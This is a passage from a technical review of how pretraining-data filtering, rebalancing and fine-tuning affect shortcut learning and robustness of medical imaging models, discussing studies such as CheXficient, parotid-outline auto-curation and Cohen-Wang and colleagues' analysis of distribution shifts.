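The experiment shows that anomaly scores can predict which images a model will misclassify. The network correctly classified 629 of the 773 hand X-rays with the lowest scores, compared with 354 in a random sample of the same size. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists MedShift among methods for detecting shift between datasets. A hospital could use such scores to send unusual X-rays to a radiologist. Deleting unusual images from the training data is riskier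 because it reduces variety.

In *Confounder-Aware Medical Data Selection for Fine-Tuning Pretrained Vision Models*, Ji, Kang and colleagues (2025) instead try to preserve variety in a very small training set. They pass the images through a network pretrained on ImageNet, reduce its features to two dimensions and look for clusters within each class. In endoscopic ultrasound images of the pancreas, they attribute the clusters to different ultrasound machines. They then take images from every cluster in proportion to its size, some near the centre and others further out.

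Ji and colleagues tested the method on ultrasound images, photographs of newborns with and without jaundice, and patches of lymph-node tissue. It outperformed random selection and several other methods on all three datasets with between 8 and 128 images per class. In one comparison with 8 images per class, it had an F1 score of 61.4%, against 50.5% for random selection. With 128 per class, the scores were 67.4% and 64.8%. The advantage shrinks because a larger random sample is less likely to miss a cluster.

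On the ultrasound data, training on 16 images per class even gave better results than training on the full set of about 2,450 images. But the training and test images came from a random split of a single dataset, so both came from the same mixture of machines. The result therefore provides little evidence about how the model would perform at a new hospital.

Despite its name, the method also preserves the link between a confounder and the disease, because it selects a representative sample. In the two-hospital example, 700 of the 750 diseased images come from hospital A, and 950 of the 1,250 healthy ones come from hospital B. If the clusters matched the hospitals, the method would choose 15 diseased images from A and 1 from B, and 3 healthy images from A and 13 from B. The shortcut "diseased if from A" would be right for 28 of these 32 images. Balancing would instead choose equal numbers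 from each hospital.

### Removing badly outlined organs

Strijbis, Gurney-Champion and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Impact of annotation imperfections and auto-curation*, because they retrained a deep network on filtered data and tested it on an outside dataset. Before radiotherapy for head and neck cancer, doctors outline healthy organs on a CT scan so that the treatment can spare them. The researchers trained networks to outline one of these organs, the parotid gland, which produces saliva. They had 1,925 outlines by 18 doctors, all on scans from the same machine in Amsterdam.

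They measured agreement with the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × (volume in both outlines) / (volume of one outline + volume of the other)

The Dice score is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that do not overlap. Two outlines of 1,000 cubic millimetres each that share 858 cubic millimetres have a Dice score of 0.858.

The filter relies on networks' tendency to learn common patterns before they memorise errors. Strijbis and colleagues train a network for a quarter of the usual time, test it on its own training cases and delete those with the lowest Dice. They then train a new network from scratch on the remaining cases. The Dice score simply measures how difficult each case is for the first network, so the filter can also delete a correct outline of an unusual gland.

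The filter was first tested on deliberately damaged outlines. When 30% of the training outlines were wrong, it found nearly all of them. Median Dice on clean test cases rose from 0.872 to 0.884 when the errors all went in the same direction, and to 0.883 when they were random.

With the real outlines, the researchers removed 0% to 90% of the cases. On an external dataset from a segmentation competition, removing the worst 20% raised median Dice from 0.858 to 0.877 and reduced the average distance between the surfaces of the two outlines from 1.29 mm to 1.18 mm. Removing 75% or more gave worse external results than no filtering, presumably because too few good cases remained.

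The gain is probably real but smaller than the headline figure. When Strijbis and colleagues repeated the training ten times with and without the 20% filter, median Dice rose from 0.861 to 0.873. When they combined the ten networks in each set, Dice was 0.871 without filtering and 0.877 with it. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit by combining several networks trained without the filter, though this takes more computing.

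The researchers also deleted cases at random at the same rates, but the comparison they repeated was between the filtered and the full data. Losing a random fifth of the cases would be unlikely to improve the network, so the choice of cases probably explains the gain. However, they picked 20% after seeing the results, including those on the external dataset, so that dataset was part of model selection and does not strictly count as an unseen hospital. Strijbis and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit may be overestimated and recommend removing a more cautious 15%.

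It is less clear why filtering helped on the external data. Strijbis and colleagues suggest that it reduces habits specific to one hospital, such as leaving out part of the gland. If so, it should also have helped on the 50 Amsterdam cases whose outlines they had checked by hand, but it made no evident difference there. For a different salivary gland, filtering raised Dice slightly on Amsterdam cases, from 0.893 to 0.897. The competition's outlines of that gland departed too far from the guidelines to serve as an external test.

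A manual check of 50 deleted cases found serious faults in 40 and no substantial fault in only one. This suggests using the scores to decide which cases a doctor should review, since correcting a case is more useful than deleting it. In the pneumonia study, 52 of the 100 least valuable images showed pneumonia that the labels had missed. Deleting those images stops them from harming the model, but correcting their labels would have added 52 examples of the disease to a training set with only 200 pneumonia labels.

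## The case for filtering the pretraining data

Some researchers want to select data before pretraining, because deleting images from a labelled dataset afterwards does not by itself change the features that the network has learned.

Proponents of filtering see three problems in large medical image collections. Many images are redundant, because hospitals take thousands of similar X-rays of healthy chests. The collections are imbalanced, so common findings influence training far more than rare ones. They are also noisy, with wrong labels, damaged images and reports from the wrong patient.

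The case for filtering at this stage assumes that fine-tuning won't repair the features a model learns from unfiltered data, and some evidence suggests that it often doesn't. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that all ten models it tested strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from. When classifiers built on these models mistook one cancer type for another, it was often because the image resembled images of the wrong type from the same centre. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) attached 17 simple classifiers to different layers of a frozen X-ray network and found signs of shortcut learning at several depths. However, those classifiers learned from labelled X-rays, so pretraining may only have made the shortcut cue available, and training on the labels may have linked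 it to the disease.

### How CheXficient selects X-rays

*A data- and compute-efficient chest X-ray foundation model beyond aggressive scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents CheXficient, a model pretrained on about 280,000 (22.7%) of the 1,235,004 pairs of X-rays and reports in 13 public datasets. Pretraining took about 60 hours of GPU time, compared with 220 for the same network trained on every pair.

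The selection takes place during the first pass through the data:

1. An image encoder and a text encoder turn each X-ray and its report into two lists of numbers. Joined together, the lists place the pair at a point in a space where similar pairs lie close to each other. The method handles 640 pairs at a time.
2. It measures the distance from each pair to the nearest of six prototypes. A prototype is a weighted average of the pairs around it, so it tends to sit where pairs are dense.
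3. It discards the most distant 5% as likely errors, then keeps roughly the next most distant 10%. From the rest it keeps about ten pairs per prototype, chosen to be as far apart as possible.
4. The network trains on the selected pairs, and the prototypes move gradually towards the new averages. They have to move because training keeps changing where the encoders place each pair.

With these settings the method keeps about 120 of every 640 pairs. The selected pairs are then reused for the other 19 passes.

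Wang and colleagues favour distant pairs because a pair close to a prototype resembles many others and adds little. A distant pair is more likely to include a rare disease, unusual anatomy or an uncommon description.

The training loss has the same form as the contrastive loss in REMEDIS, but it pairs each X-ray with its report instead of an altered copy, so the network learns to pick out each X-ray's own report from the batch. This suggests one way redundancy could do harm. If 60 reports in a batch describe a normal chest in the same words, no model can identify which one belongs to a particular normal X-ray, so the loss for that X-ray cannot fall below log 60, or about 4.1. With ten such reports, the minimum is 2.3. With the larger group, more of the training goes toward separating pairs that have no medical difference.

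The same loss can also encourage a hospital shortcut. Reports average 30 tokens (words or parts of words) in PadChest and 98 in CheXpert, so a network that recognises the hospital from an image can rule out many wrong reports by their length. Because reports mention diseases, pretraining on them can also link a hospital to a disease, which pretraining on images alone cannot do. Selecting distant pairs does not remove the incentive to learn the hospital shortcut.

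### What CheXficient gained

Wang and colleagues compared CheXficient with the full-data model on eight zero-shot tasks. In these tasks, a model gets no further training and classifies each X-ray by checking whether the image fits a phrase such as "pneumonia" better than "no pneumonia".

| Dataset | CheXficient's AUROC | Compared with the full-data model |
|---|---|---|
| SIIM-PTX (collapsed lung) | 0.9074 | Better |
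| CheXpert | 0.8535 | Better |
| VinDr-CXR | 0.9005 | Better |
| Pneumonia2017 (children) | 0.9659 | Similar |
| TBX11K (tuberculosis) | 0.8248 | Similar |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.6866 | Similar |
| VinDr-PCXR (children) | 0.7019 | Similar |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.7308 | Worse |

"Similar" means a statistical test over five training runs found no significant difference. With so few runs, the test could miss a small difference.

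The study also included a control model pretrained on 280,000 pairs drawn at random. CheXficient beat this control on all eight datasets. On SIIM-PTX the control scored 0.8306, so the choice of pairs added 0.077. CheXficient also beat the full-data model there, so choosing the pairs well more than made up for losing 77% of the data. On ChestX-ray14, by contrast, the method needed about half of the full dataset to match the full-data model.

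The benefit carried over to tasks that required further training. With the image encoder frozen, CheXficient matched the random control's accuracy at classifying diseases with about a tenth of the labelled images. It needed 10–30% of the labelled images to match the control at outlining lungs, ribs and collapsed lungs.

Three of the zero-shot datasets (SIIM-PTX, Pneumonia2017 and TBX11K) were meant to be external, but SIIM-PTX is doubtful. SIIM, the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, made it by annotating public NIH X-rays, and *Leveraging anatomical constraints with uncertainty for pneumothorax segmentation* describes it as a subset of ChestX-ray14. ChestX-ray14 was one of the 13 pretraining datasets, so the pretraining pool included X-rays from the same hospital and may have included some of the test images. On the other two external datasets, CheXficient matched but did not beat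 the full-data model.

The selected data contained a moderately higher share of unusual pairs. About 32% came from the sparsest quarter of the collection, compared with the 25% expected from random selection. The share of X-rays with no finding fell sharply, and zero-shot AUROC rose for 16 of 26 VinDr-CXR categories. AUROC did not reliably rise for the rarest conditions, such as lung cysts and broken collarbones, each of which made up less than 0.1% of the VinDr-CXR training data. Wang and colleagues suspect that the selected data still had too few examples of these conditions to learn from.

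They also found that the method favoured young children, people over 65, frontal views and longer reports. They did not report how it changed each hospital's share of the data or the disease rates within hospitals, so the method could have strengthened or weakened a link between hospital and disease.

### Balancing 350 million tissue tiles

In *Revisiting Automatic Data Curation for Vision Foundation Models in Digital Pathology*, Chen, Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues (2025) tried to balance a collection without using labels. They divided 11,666 cancer slides from TCGA and 25,430 healthy-tissue slides from GTEx, another public collection, into about 350 million tiles. An existing pathology model, UNI, turned each tile into a list of numbers.

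Chen and colleagues then grouped the tiles with k-means, which assigns each tile to the nearest of a set number of cluster centres and adjusts the centres until they fit the tiles. K-means puts more centres where tiles are dense, so drawing equally from the clusters would still favour common tissue. To reduce this effect, they repeatedly clustered the centres. Their main hierarchy had levels of 3.5 million, 35,000, 350 and 62 clusters, and at each level the clusters spread more evenly over the range of tissue.

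To select N tiles, the method starts with the top-level clusters and looks for a limit n that makes

Σ min(n, size of cluster i)

as close as possible to N. Each cluster contributes n tiles, or all of its tiles if it has fewer. The method divides each contribution among the smaller clusters below in the same way, and picks tiles at random at the bottom.

This creates a trade-off between size and balance, as an example with three clusters shows.

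| Tiles selected | From a cluster of 1,000 | From a cluster of 100 | From a cluster of 20 | Largest cluster's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 33% |
| 240 | 120 | 100 | 20 | 50% |
| 600 | 480 | 100 | 20 | 80% |
| All 1,120 | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 89% |

Once the small clusters run out, every further tile comes from the large ones. In the real collection, any selection of more than 1% of the tiles was substantially imbalanced. Chen and colleagues mostly used 10%, which was enough data for pretraining but still left common tissue over-represented.

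Their solution was batch stratification, in which each training batch of 2,048 tiles contains an equal number from each of the 62 top-level clusters, and tiles the network has seen least often come first. In the 600-tile example, each tile from the smallest cluster would appear 24 times as often as a tile from the largest. Stratification therefore reweights the tiles that remain after the filter has removed most of the data.

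The next table gives average results, in percent, for eight single-tile tasks (balanced accuracy) and nine whole-slide tasks (AUROC). For comparison, the researchers also selected tiles evenly from 266 categories based on tissue type and diagnosis.

| Pretraining data | Batches | Tile tasks | Slide tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tiles | Random | 79.9 | 82.6 |
| 10%, by category | Random | 78.9 | 81.8 |
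| 10%, by category | Stratified | 80.8 | 82.8 |
| 10%, by cluster | Random | 79.8 | 81.5 |
| 10%, by cluster | Stratified | 82.0 | 83.3 |

Selection alone did no better than the full collection, and it did worse on slide tasks. Results improved only when selection was combined with stratified batches. The comparison lacks a random 10% subset as a control. It also lacks a model trained on all the tiles with stratified batches, which might have done just as well even with no tiles removed.

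The averages don't show how much the results varied between tasks. The score for classifying breast tissue in one dataset rose from 85.0% to 91.2%, but the score for detecting cancer in lymph nodes, the task most like Camelyon17, fell from 91.1% to 90.8%. Peer reviewers criticised Chen and colleagues for omitting error bars and for using only UNI to define the clusters. One also doubted that the method would scale to the largest collections, which could contain tens of billions of tiles.

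Unlike CheXficient, this method did not reduce training time. Every model trained on about 350 million tiles, counting repeats, so a model with a tenth of the data trained on each tile about ten times on average.

The study also did not measure whether the models became less sensitive to the hospital or scanner. This was worth testing because cell colour was among the features that best distinguished the clusters. If some clusters correspond to stains, drawing equally from them would also balance the stains, which might help with acquisition shift. Equal sampling would not have this benefit if colour instead reflects tissue type.

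### Noise inherited from pretraining

Both of those methods mainly address redundancy and imbalance. In *From Pretraining to Pathology*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2025) examined noise. They started from earlier evidence that a few wrong labels in pretraining can raise accuracy on familiar data while lowering it on data from elsewhere. Researchers call this catastrophic inheritance, because the later model inherits a fault from data that its developers may never have seen.

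Sun and colleagues pretrained networks on ImageNet with between 0% and 30% of the labels corrupted. They then froze each network and trained a new final layer for three medical datasets: Camelyon17, HAM10000 and the NIH chest X-rays. This isolates the effect of pretraining, since the medical labels are the same each time.

As the noise increased, two statistics of the networks' features fell. For a feature F with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they are, apart from small-sample corrections,

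skewness = average of ((F − μ) / σ)³

kurtosis = average of ((F − μ) / σ)⁴ − 3

Skewness measures how lopsided a feature's values are, and kurtosis measures how much a few extreme values dominate. A feature that is 1 for the 5% of images with a certain pattern and 0 for the rest has a skewness of 4.1 and a kurtosis of 15.1. If the feature becomes less specific and is 1 for 30% of images, its skewness drops to 0.9 and its kurtosis to −1.2. Sun and colleagues interpret the decline in both measures as a loss of the fine distinctions that tasks such as reading tissue slides depend on.

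Their remedy leaves the pretrained network unchanged. During fine-tuning, they add two terms to the loss that push skewness and kurtosis back up. They report that this consistently improves accuracy on data from other domains, including for PLIP, a model pretrained on pathology images from Twitter.

The study supports the claim that faults in pretraining data can persist, but its remedy is an alternative to filtering that doesn't require access to the pretraining collection, which many hospitals would not have. The noise experiment compares wrong labels with correct ones, so it doesn't test the effect of deleting the mislabeled examples, which would eliminate the errors but also shrink the dataset by 30%. Randomly wrong labels are also a different problem from a shortcut.

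Researchers still disagree about how noise affects the features. *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks* (2023) found that noise weakens the main directions in which the features vary and spreads the variation over more directions. Fine-tuning methods based on this idea try to strengthen the main directions again. *Stabilizing Feature Geometry in Noisy Pretrained Models for Robust Downstream Tasks* argues that these methods wrongly assume noise leaves the directions themselves unchanged.

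### Editing images instead of removing them

Developers can also change what a network learns from pretraining by altering the images. Lu, Juodelyte and colleagues (2024) altered images' spatial frequencies in *Exploring connections of spectral analysis and transfer learning in medical imaging*. Low frequencies make up an image's broad shapes, and high frequencies make up its fine texture, including much of the scanner noise.

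They measured the strength of each frequency ω by adding up its contributions in every direction φ:

PSD(ω) = ∫ |F(X)(ω cos φ, ω sin φ)| dφ

F(X) is the Fourier transform of the image X, which expresses the image as a sum of waves. If X is instead a map of how much a slight change to each pixel would change a network's loss, the same formula shows which frequencies the network is most sensitive to.

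Lu and colleagues fine-tuned networks on 375 lung CT images and 375 knee MRI images, with a shortcut planted in each set. In the CT task, they added noise to some of the malignant training images. In testing they added it to all the benign images instead, so a network that had learned to treat noise as a sign of cancer would do badly. The MRI task worked the same way, with artificial smoothing as the shortcut.

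A network pretrained on ImageNet relied on these shortcuts more than one pretrained on RadImageNet, a collection of radiology images. The ImageNet network was also more sensitive to the middle and high frequencies where the planted artefacts were strongest. Fine-tuning changed these sensitivities somewhat but largely preserved the difference between the networks.

The researchers then removed the high frequencies from the ImageNet pretraining images, and the resulting network resisted the shortcuts about as well as the original RadImageNet network or better. They also gave all frequencies in the RadImageNet images equal strength, which made high frequencies more prominent, and the network pretrained on those images started using the shortcuts.

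Getting the expected effect in both directions is good evidence that pretraining data can influence which shortcuts a model learns later. The ImageNet result is less clear-cut, though. Many of the 1,000 ImageNet classes were hard to tell apart without fine detail, so Lu and colleagues merged them into three, and this simpler task could also have changed which features the network learned.

Editing also requires developers to know roughly which frequencies the shortcut occupies. Some diseases show up as fine texture, so a network that ignores scanner noise might miss them. Lu and colleagues did not test other kinds of shortcuts, such as metal markers or chest tubes.

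### Rare images and faulty images

A filter that favours unusual images can also favour errors, since a mismatched report may put a pair as far from the prototypes as a rare disease does. CheXficient's removal of the most distant 5% is a partial safeguard, because a fixed cut-off may delete examples of the rarest diseases along with the errors and still keep moderately unusual errors.

Patsatzi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Guided Data Curation for 3D Medical Vision-Language Pretraining*, used the opposite rule, even though four of the six researchers had also worked on CheXficient. They kept the pairs most similar to a small, trusted reference set. Their main experiments used abdominal CT scans and their reports from two institutions. For each reference pair, the method finds the nearest scans and, separately, the nearest reports. It ranks the candidates by each kind of similarity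 and combines the ranks:

score = 1 / (60 + image rank) + 1 / (60 + report rank)

A pair ranked 50th on both lists scores 0.0182, while a pair ranked first for its image but 1,000th for its report scores 0.0173. The formula therefore tends to reject a typical scan with an unsuitable report.

With 4,500 pairs selected from a pool of 35,000, models trained on the pairs closest to the reference had an F1 score of 0.742 at the reference institution, compared with 0.648 for random selection. Repeatedly picking the pair farthest from those already chosen gave a score of 0.529. CheXficient uses a similar procedure within its clusters, but only after removing extreme outliers. The comparison shows that seeking variety can be worse than choosing at random, but it doesn't show that CheXficient's rule would fail on CT scans.

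The comparison somewhat favours similarity, because the reference set and the main test set came from the same institution. A second experiment is more informative about performance at a new hospital. Patsatzi and colleagues selected 30% of one institution's 15,000 pairs and tested the model there and at another institution that had supplied no training data.

| Test institution | All data | Random 30% | Selected 30% | Effect of the choice | Effect of size |
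|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 0.741 | 0.669 | 0.708 | +0.039 | −0.072 |
| Unseen | 0.689 | 0.635 | 0.700 | +0.065 | −0.054 |

Selection clearly beat random removal at both institutions. Compared with using all the data, selection lowered F1 at the training institution and raised it by 0.011 at the unseen one. That gain is too small to rely on, as the confidence intervals overlap. In another experiment, changing only the number of neighbours per reference pair lowered the unseen institution's score from 0.715 to 0.681.

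A reference set can also contain a shortcut. If most of its sick patients were scanned on one machine, the filter could favour pairs with the same pattern. Patsatzi and colleagues found that balancing the reference set's disease rates, which might seem a sensible precaution, lowered F1 by 10–14%. They suggest that the nearest neighbours of a balanced set are not necessarily balanced.

### Efficiency and robustness

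Filtering that matches the accuracy of a model trained on the full dataset, with a quarter of the computing, is useful to a hospital or university with a small budget. It does not mean that the model is more robust to a new scanner or a different disease rate. A model trained on the smaller dataset could have the same accuracy and rely on the same shortcuts.

| Study | Change to the pretraining data | Test of robustness |
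|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Removed 77% of pairs | Outside datasets, but no named shift |
| Chen and colleagues | Removed 90% of tiles | Independent datasets, but no named shift |
| Patsatzi and colleagues | Removed 70% of pairs | An unseen hospital, with the cause of the shift not isolated |
| Sun and colleagues | Corrupted up to 30% of labels | Data from other domains |
| Lu and colleagues | Altered the frequencies in every image | Planted noise and smoothing shortcuts |

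Only Lu and colleagues measured resistance to a named shortcut, and they removed no images. To test filtering directly, researchers could introduce a link between hospital and disease into a pretraining collection, then pretrain one model on all of it, one on a filtered version and one on a random subset the same size as the filtered version. They would then fine-tune all three models identically and test them on data in which the link is reversed.

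Some evidence from pathology favours larger collections. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues compared 20 models and found a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of pretraining data and robustness to differences between medical centres. Models trained on more data may also differ in size, design and the variety of their sources, so the correlation does not show that deleting redundant images would do harm. It does put the burden of proof on anyone who expects a smaller collection to make a model more robust.

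Fine-tuning may also repair more than supporters of pretraining filters assume. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) further trained ten pathology models, without disease labels, to be less sensitive to scanners and stains. The models' average score rose from 0.72 to 0.87 on an index that is higher when a model's features reflect biology more than the medical centre. Performance on other tasks generally improved too.

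Before the extra training, the features that the model Phikon-v2 produced for lymph-node images formed clusters that partly matched the five medical centres and bore no relation to whether the tissue contained cancer. Afterwards, the clusters largely matched the presence of cancer and no longer matched the centres, even though none of the five centres had supplied images for that training. The extra training worked less well for an older model, Phikon, whose index on the same images rose only from 0.01 to 0.24. Filiot and colleagues, who work at the company Waiv, note that the index describes a model's features and does not directly measure how accurate its diagnoses would be after a shift.

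## Does pretraining make filtering unnecessary?

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) argues that pretraining cannot teach a network to ignore every shortcut. Its rule of thumb is that pretraining helps a model handle images unlike those it was fine-tuned on, but does not correct a misleading pattern within the fine-tuning data. Developers may therefore still need to filter their labelled images before fine-tuning a pretrained model.

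### In-support and out-of-support shifts

A shift is in-support if every new image could reasonably have occurred in the training data, and out-of-support otherwise. Suppose 90% of the cats in a training set are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. If the proportions later reverse, the shift is in-support, because the training set already had some outdoor cats and indoor dogs. A shift from daytime to night-time photographs is out-of-support.

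Reversing the disease rates at hospitals A and B is an in-support shift as long as both hospitals supplied sick and healthy patients. A new stain or scanner is an out-of-support shift. Moving to a new hospital often involves both.

To sort real images, Cohen-Wang and colleagues train a classifier to tell the old dataset from the new one, and they count a new image as in-support if it is at least a fifth as likely under the old distribution as under the new one. This test would be hard to use on chest X-rays. Networks distinguish X-ray datasets so easily that nearly every image from a new hospital would count as out-of-support, even when the model misreads it because of a shortcut learned in training.

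### Effective robustness

Pretrained models are often more accurate everywhere, as REMEDIS was, so a higher score at a new hospital does not prove that a model is less sensitive to the shift. Effective robustness separates the two. Researchers train many models from scratch and measure each one's accuracy on familiar and on shifted data. After a transformation with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, the pairs of accuracies often lie close to a straight line with slope a and intercept b. Effective robustness is how far a model exceeds the accuracy that this line predicts:

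effective robustness = shifted accuracy − Φ(a × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b)

Suppose a is 1 and b is −0.5. A model with 84% accuracy on familiar data should then reach 69% on shifted data. If a pretrained model scores 84% on familiar data and 75% on shifted data, its effective robustness is 6 points. If it instead scores 90% and 78%, its effective robustness is zero, because a model trained from scratch to 90% should also reach 78%.

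### Which weights survive fine-tuning

Cohen-Wang and colleagues derive their rule from logistic regression. Each input x is a list of d numbers, its label y is +1 or −1, and training looks for the weights w that minimise

L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−y wᵀx))

The analysis relies on two assumptions. The first is that the training inputs lie in a subspace, W_ref, with fewer than d dimensions, so the training data does not vary in at least one direction. The second is that the loss has a minimum, which rules out data that a linear rule can separate perfectly, since larger weights would then always reduce the loss further.

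Under these assumptions, gradient descent with a suitable learning rate takes the starting weights w_init to

ŵ = w\*_ref + proj(w_init)

The first term depends only on the training data. The second is the part of the starting weights perpendicular to W_ref.

The proof uses the fact that the gradient is a sum of training inputs, each multiplied by a number. Every training step therefore stays within W_ref and leaves the perpendicular part of the weights unchanged. Within W_ref, the loss has a single lowest point, which gradient descent reaches from any starting point.

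For example, let x₁ be +1 if an X-ray shows a certain sign of disease and −1 if it does not. At every hospital, three quarters of diseased patients and one quarter of healthy patients have the sign. Let x₂ be the scanner's texture, which is 0 at hospital A and 1 at hospital B. Half of hospital A's patients are diseased.

If all the training images come from A, x₂ is always 0. Fine-tuning then moves w₁ to log 3 (about 1.10) from any starting value but never changes w₂, so a model that starts with w₂ = 2 keeps that value.

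Adding images from hospital B, where 90% of the patients are diseased, makes the texture vary across the dataset, so the data now also determines its weight, w₂. The odds of disease at B are nine to one, so w₂ moves to log 9, or about 2.20, and better pretraining would not change that result.

### What the theorem implies for filters

Cohen-Wang and colleagues do not apply the theorem to filters, but we can infer its implications. A filter changes the training data and therefore w\*_ref, which pretraining cannot change. But if the filter removes every image that varies in some direction, the remaining data does not determine the weight in that direction, and the model keeps the pretrained weight.

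Suppose the model is used at a third hospital that has B's type of scanner and a disease rate of 50%. For a patient without the sign, the correct probability of disease is 25%. The table shows the model's estimate after training on each of three versions of the data.

| Training images | Pretrained w₂ = 0 | Pretrained w₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All images from A and B | 75% | 75% |
| A, plus B balanced to a 50% disease rate | 25% | 25% |
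| A only | 25% | 71% |

Balancing works from either starting point, but leaving out hospital B works only if the pretrained model already ignores the texture. This gives developers a reason to keep some balanced images from a problematic hospital instead of dropping it entirely.

Real networks only roughly follow the theorem. Fine-tuning usually changes a network's features as well as its final weights, and small datasets are often perfectly separable, which breaks the second assumption. Medical images also vary at least slightly in most directions. When the variation in a direction is small, the weight along it changes slowly and may still be close to its pretrained value when training stops.

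Stopping early can even preserve useful robustness. CLIP, a general model of images and text, can classify many photographs without fine-tuning. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it with a low learning rate or for only a few passes through the data, it kept substantial effective robustness, even to an in-support shift. However, these settings generally lowered its accuracy on both familiar and shifted images.

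### Tests on photographs

To test the rule on deep networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet to create two shifts of each kind. In one in-support shift, half of the training images had a colour tint specific to their class and the other half had a random tint, while all test images had random tints. In the other, common and rare classes swapped frequencies. For the out-of-support shifts, they tinted or flipped only the test images.

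Pretrained models had almost no effective robustness to the in-support shifts but substantial effective robustness to the out-of-support ones. The first tint experiment resembles a pooled dataset in which each hospital's stain predicts the disease, and the test with new tints resembles a model being used on slides with an unfamiliar stain.

They also compared 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet with 78 models trained from scratch. The largest pretrained model had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion image-text pairs. On ImageNet-V2, a newer test set that closely resembles ImageNet, no model's effective robustness exceeded 1.80%. Some of the same models gained far more on a test set of sketches.

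The 1.80% figure provides little evidence about shortcuts. Models may do worse on ImageNet-V2 simply because its images are harder, and pretraining gave little effective robustness even on the images that the classifier marked as out-of-support. Results on sketches and other artistic images fit the rule better, because pretraining helped much more with out-of-support images than with in-support ones. This remained true after adjusting for difficulty, although the in-support groups contained only 162 sketches and 588 other artworks.

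### Combining pretraining with rebalancing

If the two remedies address different failures, they should correct different errors. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this with satellite images from WILDS, the collection that includes Camelyon17-WILDS. The training images dated from 2002 to 2012 and the test images from 2016 and 2017. The team measured accuracy in the region where the model performed worst, so to score well a model had to handle both later years and under-represented regions.

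They used Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) for the regional problem. DFR trains a network normally, then retrains only its final layer on data in which every group has equal total weight. It resembles balancing, but the rest of the network still learns from all the data.

Pretraining and DFR each improved effective robustness, and using both improved it most. Over 64 trials, the two methods corrected mostly different images, and the combination corrected most of the images in both sets. The experiment does not fully separate the two causes, because DFR retrained the final layer on a validation set that had shifted from the training data. Some of its benefit could have come from seeing newer images.

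In a second test, on small photographs with misleading tints and unfamiliar black borders, the errors corrected by pretraining and by balancing overlapped more, as expected when every test image had both problems. Combining the two methods gave the highest accuracy on the shifted images, but not the highest effective robustness.

### Fine-tuning on 64 faces

Pretraining could also make it practical to select fine-tuning images very strictly. A small, carefully chosen dataset may lack variety, but a pretrained network has already learned from varied images.

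Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this on the CelebA faces, where models trained to recognise blond hair can use gender as a shortcut. They took 32 images of women and used an image-editing model to make a copy of each with the opposite hair colour. They kept only the changes inside the hair, so that features such as age and skin tone could not predict the label.

CLIP fine-tuned on these 64 images had high accuracy and high effective robustness. When the researchers fine-tuned it on all of CelebA instead, it had very little effective robustness. Networks trained from scratch on edited pairs were also robust, but needed many more images to reach comparable accuracy. The pretrained model was also better at generalizing from women to men.

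The fine-tuning used 64 images, but choosing the training settings took many more. The researchers repeatedly drew small datasets from a pool of 16,000 original and edited images and measured the resulting models' accuracy. The comparison also lacks a random-removal control, in which CLIP would be fine-tuned on 64 randomly chosen CelebA images.

Editing also differs from filtering because it creates counterexamples that the original dataset may not contain. A set of 64 unedited photos of women, half of them blond, is closer to what a filter would produce. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that this kind of balancing was less effective than editing but still produced a model with high accuracy and high effective robustness. Balancing may be safer for medical images, where an edit could accidentally add or remove a sign of disease.

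### When the starting point is biased

The women-only datasets gave CLIP no information about whether gender should affect its predictions for men. The model did well because pretraining had given it a good starting point. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022), a similar dataset failed when the starting point was bad.

Salman's team first trained a network to judge age from faces, using a dataset in which most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women. They then fine-tuned it on equal numbers of old and young women. The network still tended to call men old and women young, whether they had retrained every layer or only the last. The same failure appears in the bottom-right cell of the table above, where removing hospital B left the pretrained texture weight in place.

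Adding men did not remove all the bias when Salman and colleagues retrained only the last layer on equal numbers of old and young men and women. The theorem does not explain this result, because gender varied in the balanced data. The frozen features probably mixed age with gender, much as the haze measurement in the earlier example mixed disease with the scanner, so the last layer could not use one without the other.

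Another experiment suggests that full fine-tuning can help remove a bias learned in pretraining. Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, so that the pretrained model associated the square with dogs. They then added the square at random to images from every class in the fine-tuning data. Full fine-tuning on these images removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not remove it completely.

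The bias also carried over when only a small share of the pretraining images had the square, and increasing that share did not consistently make it worse. A filter that removed most of the images causing a bias might therefore achieve little if a few remained in the pretraining collection.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic. They also found that fine-tuned models can inherit biases from pretraining, but relatively small changes to the fine-tuning dataset corrected these biases, often with almost no loss of performance. The composition of the fine-tuning data matters in both sets of results, which suggests choosing it with the pretrained model's faults in mind.

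Developers can also limit the effect of fine-tuning by combining the fine-tuned model with the original pretrained one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that this can improve robustness even when the fine-tuning data contains a shortcut, because the original model never learned from that data. This is perhaps the best argument that pretraining could replace filtering, but the method works only if the pretrained model can already do the task and has not learned the same shortcut. A model pretrained on X-rays and their reports, such as CheXficient, could have learned to link hospitals to diseases before any fine-tuning.

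### ImageNet and RadImageNet

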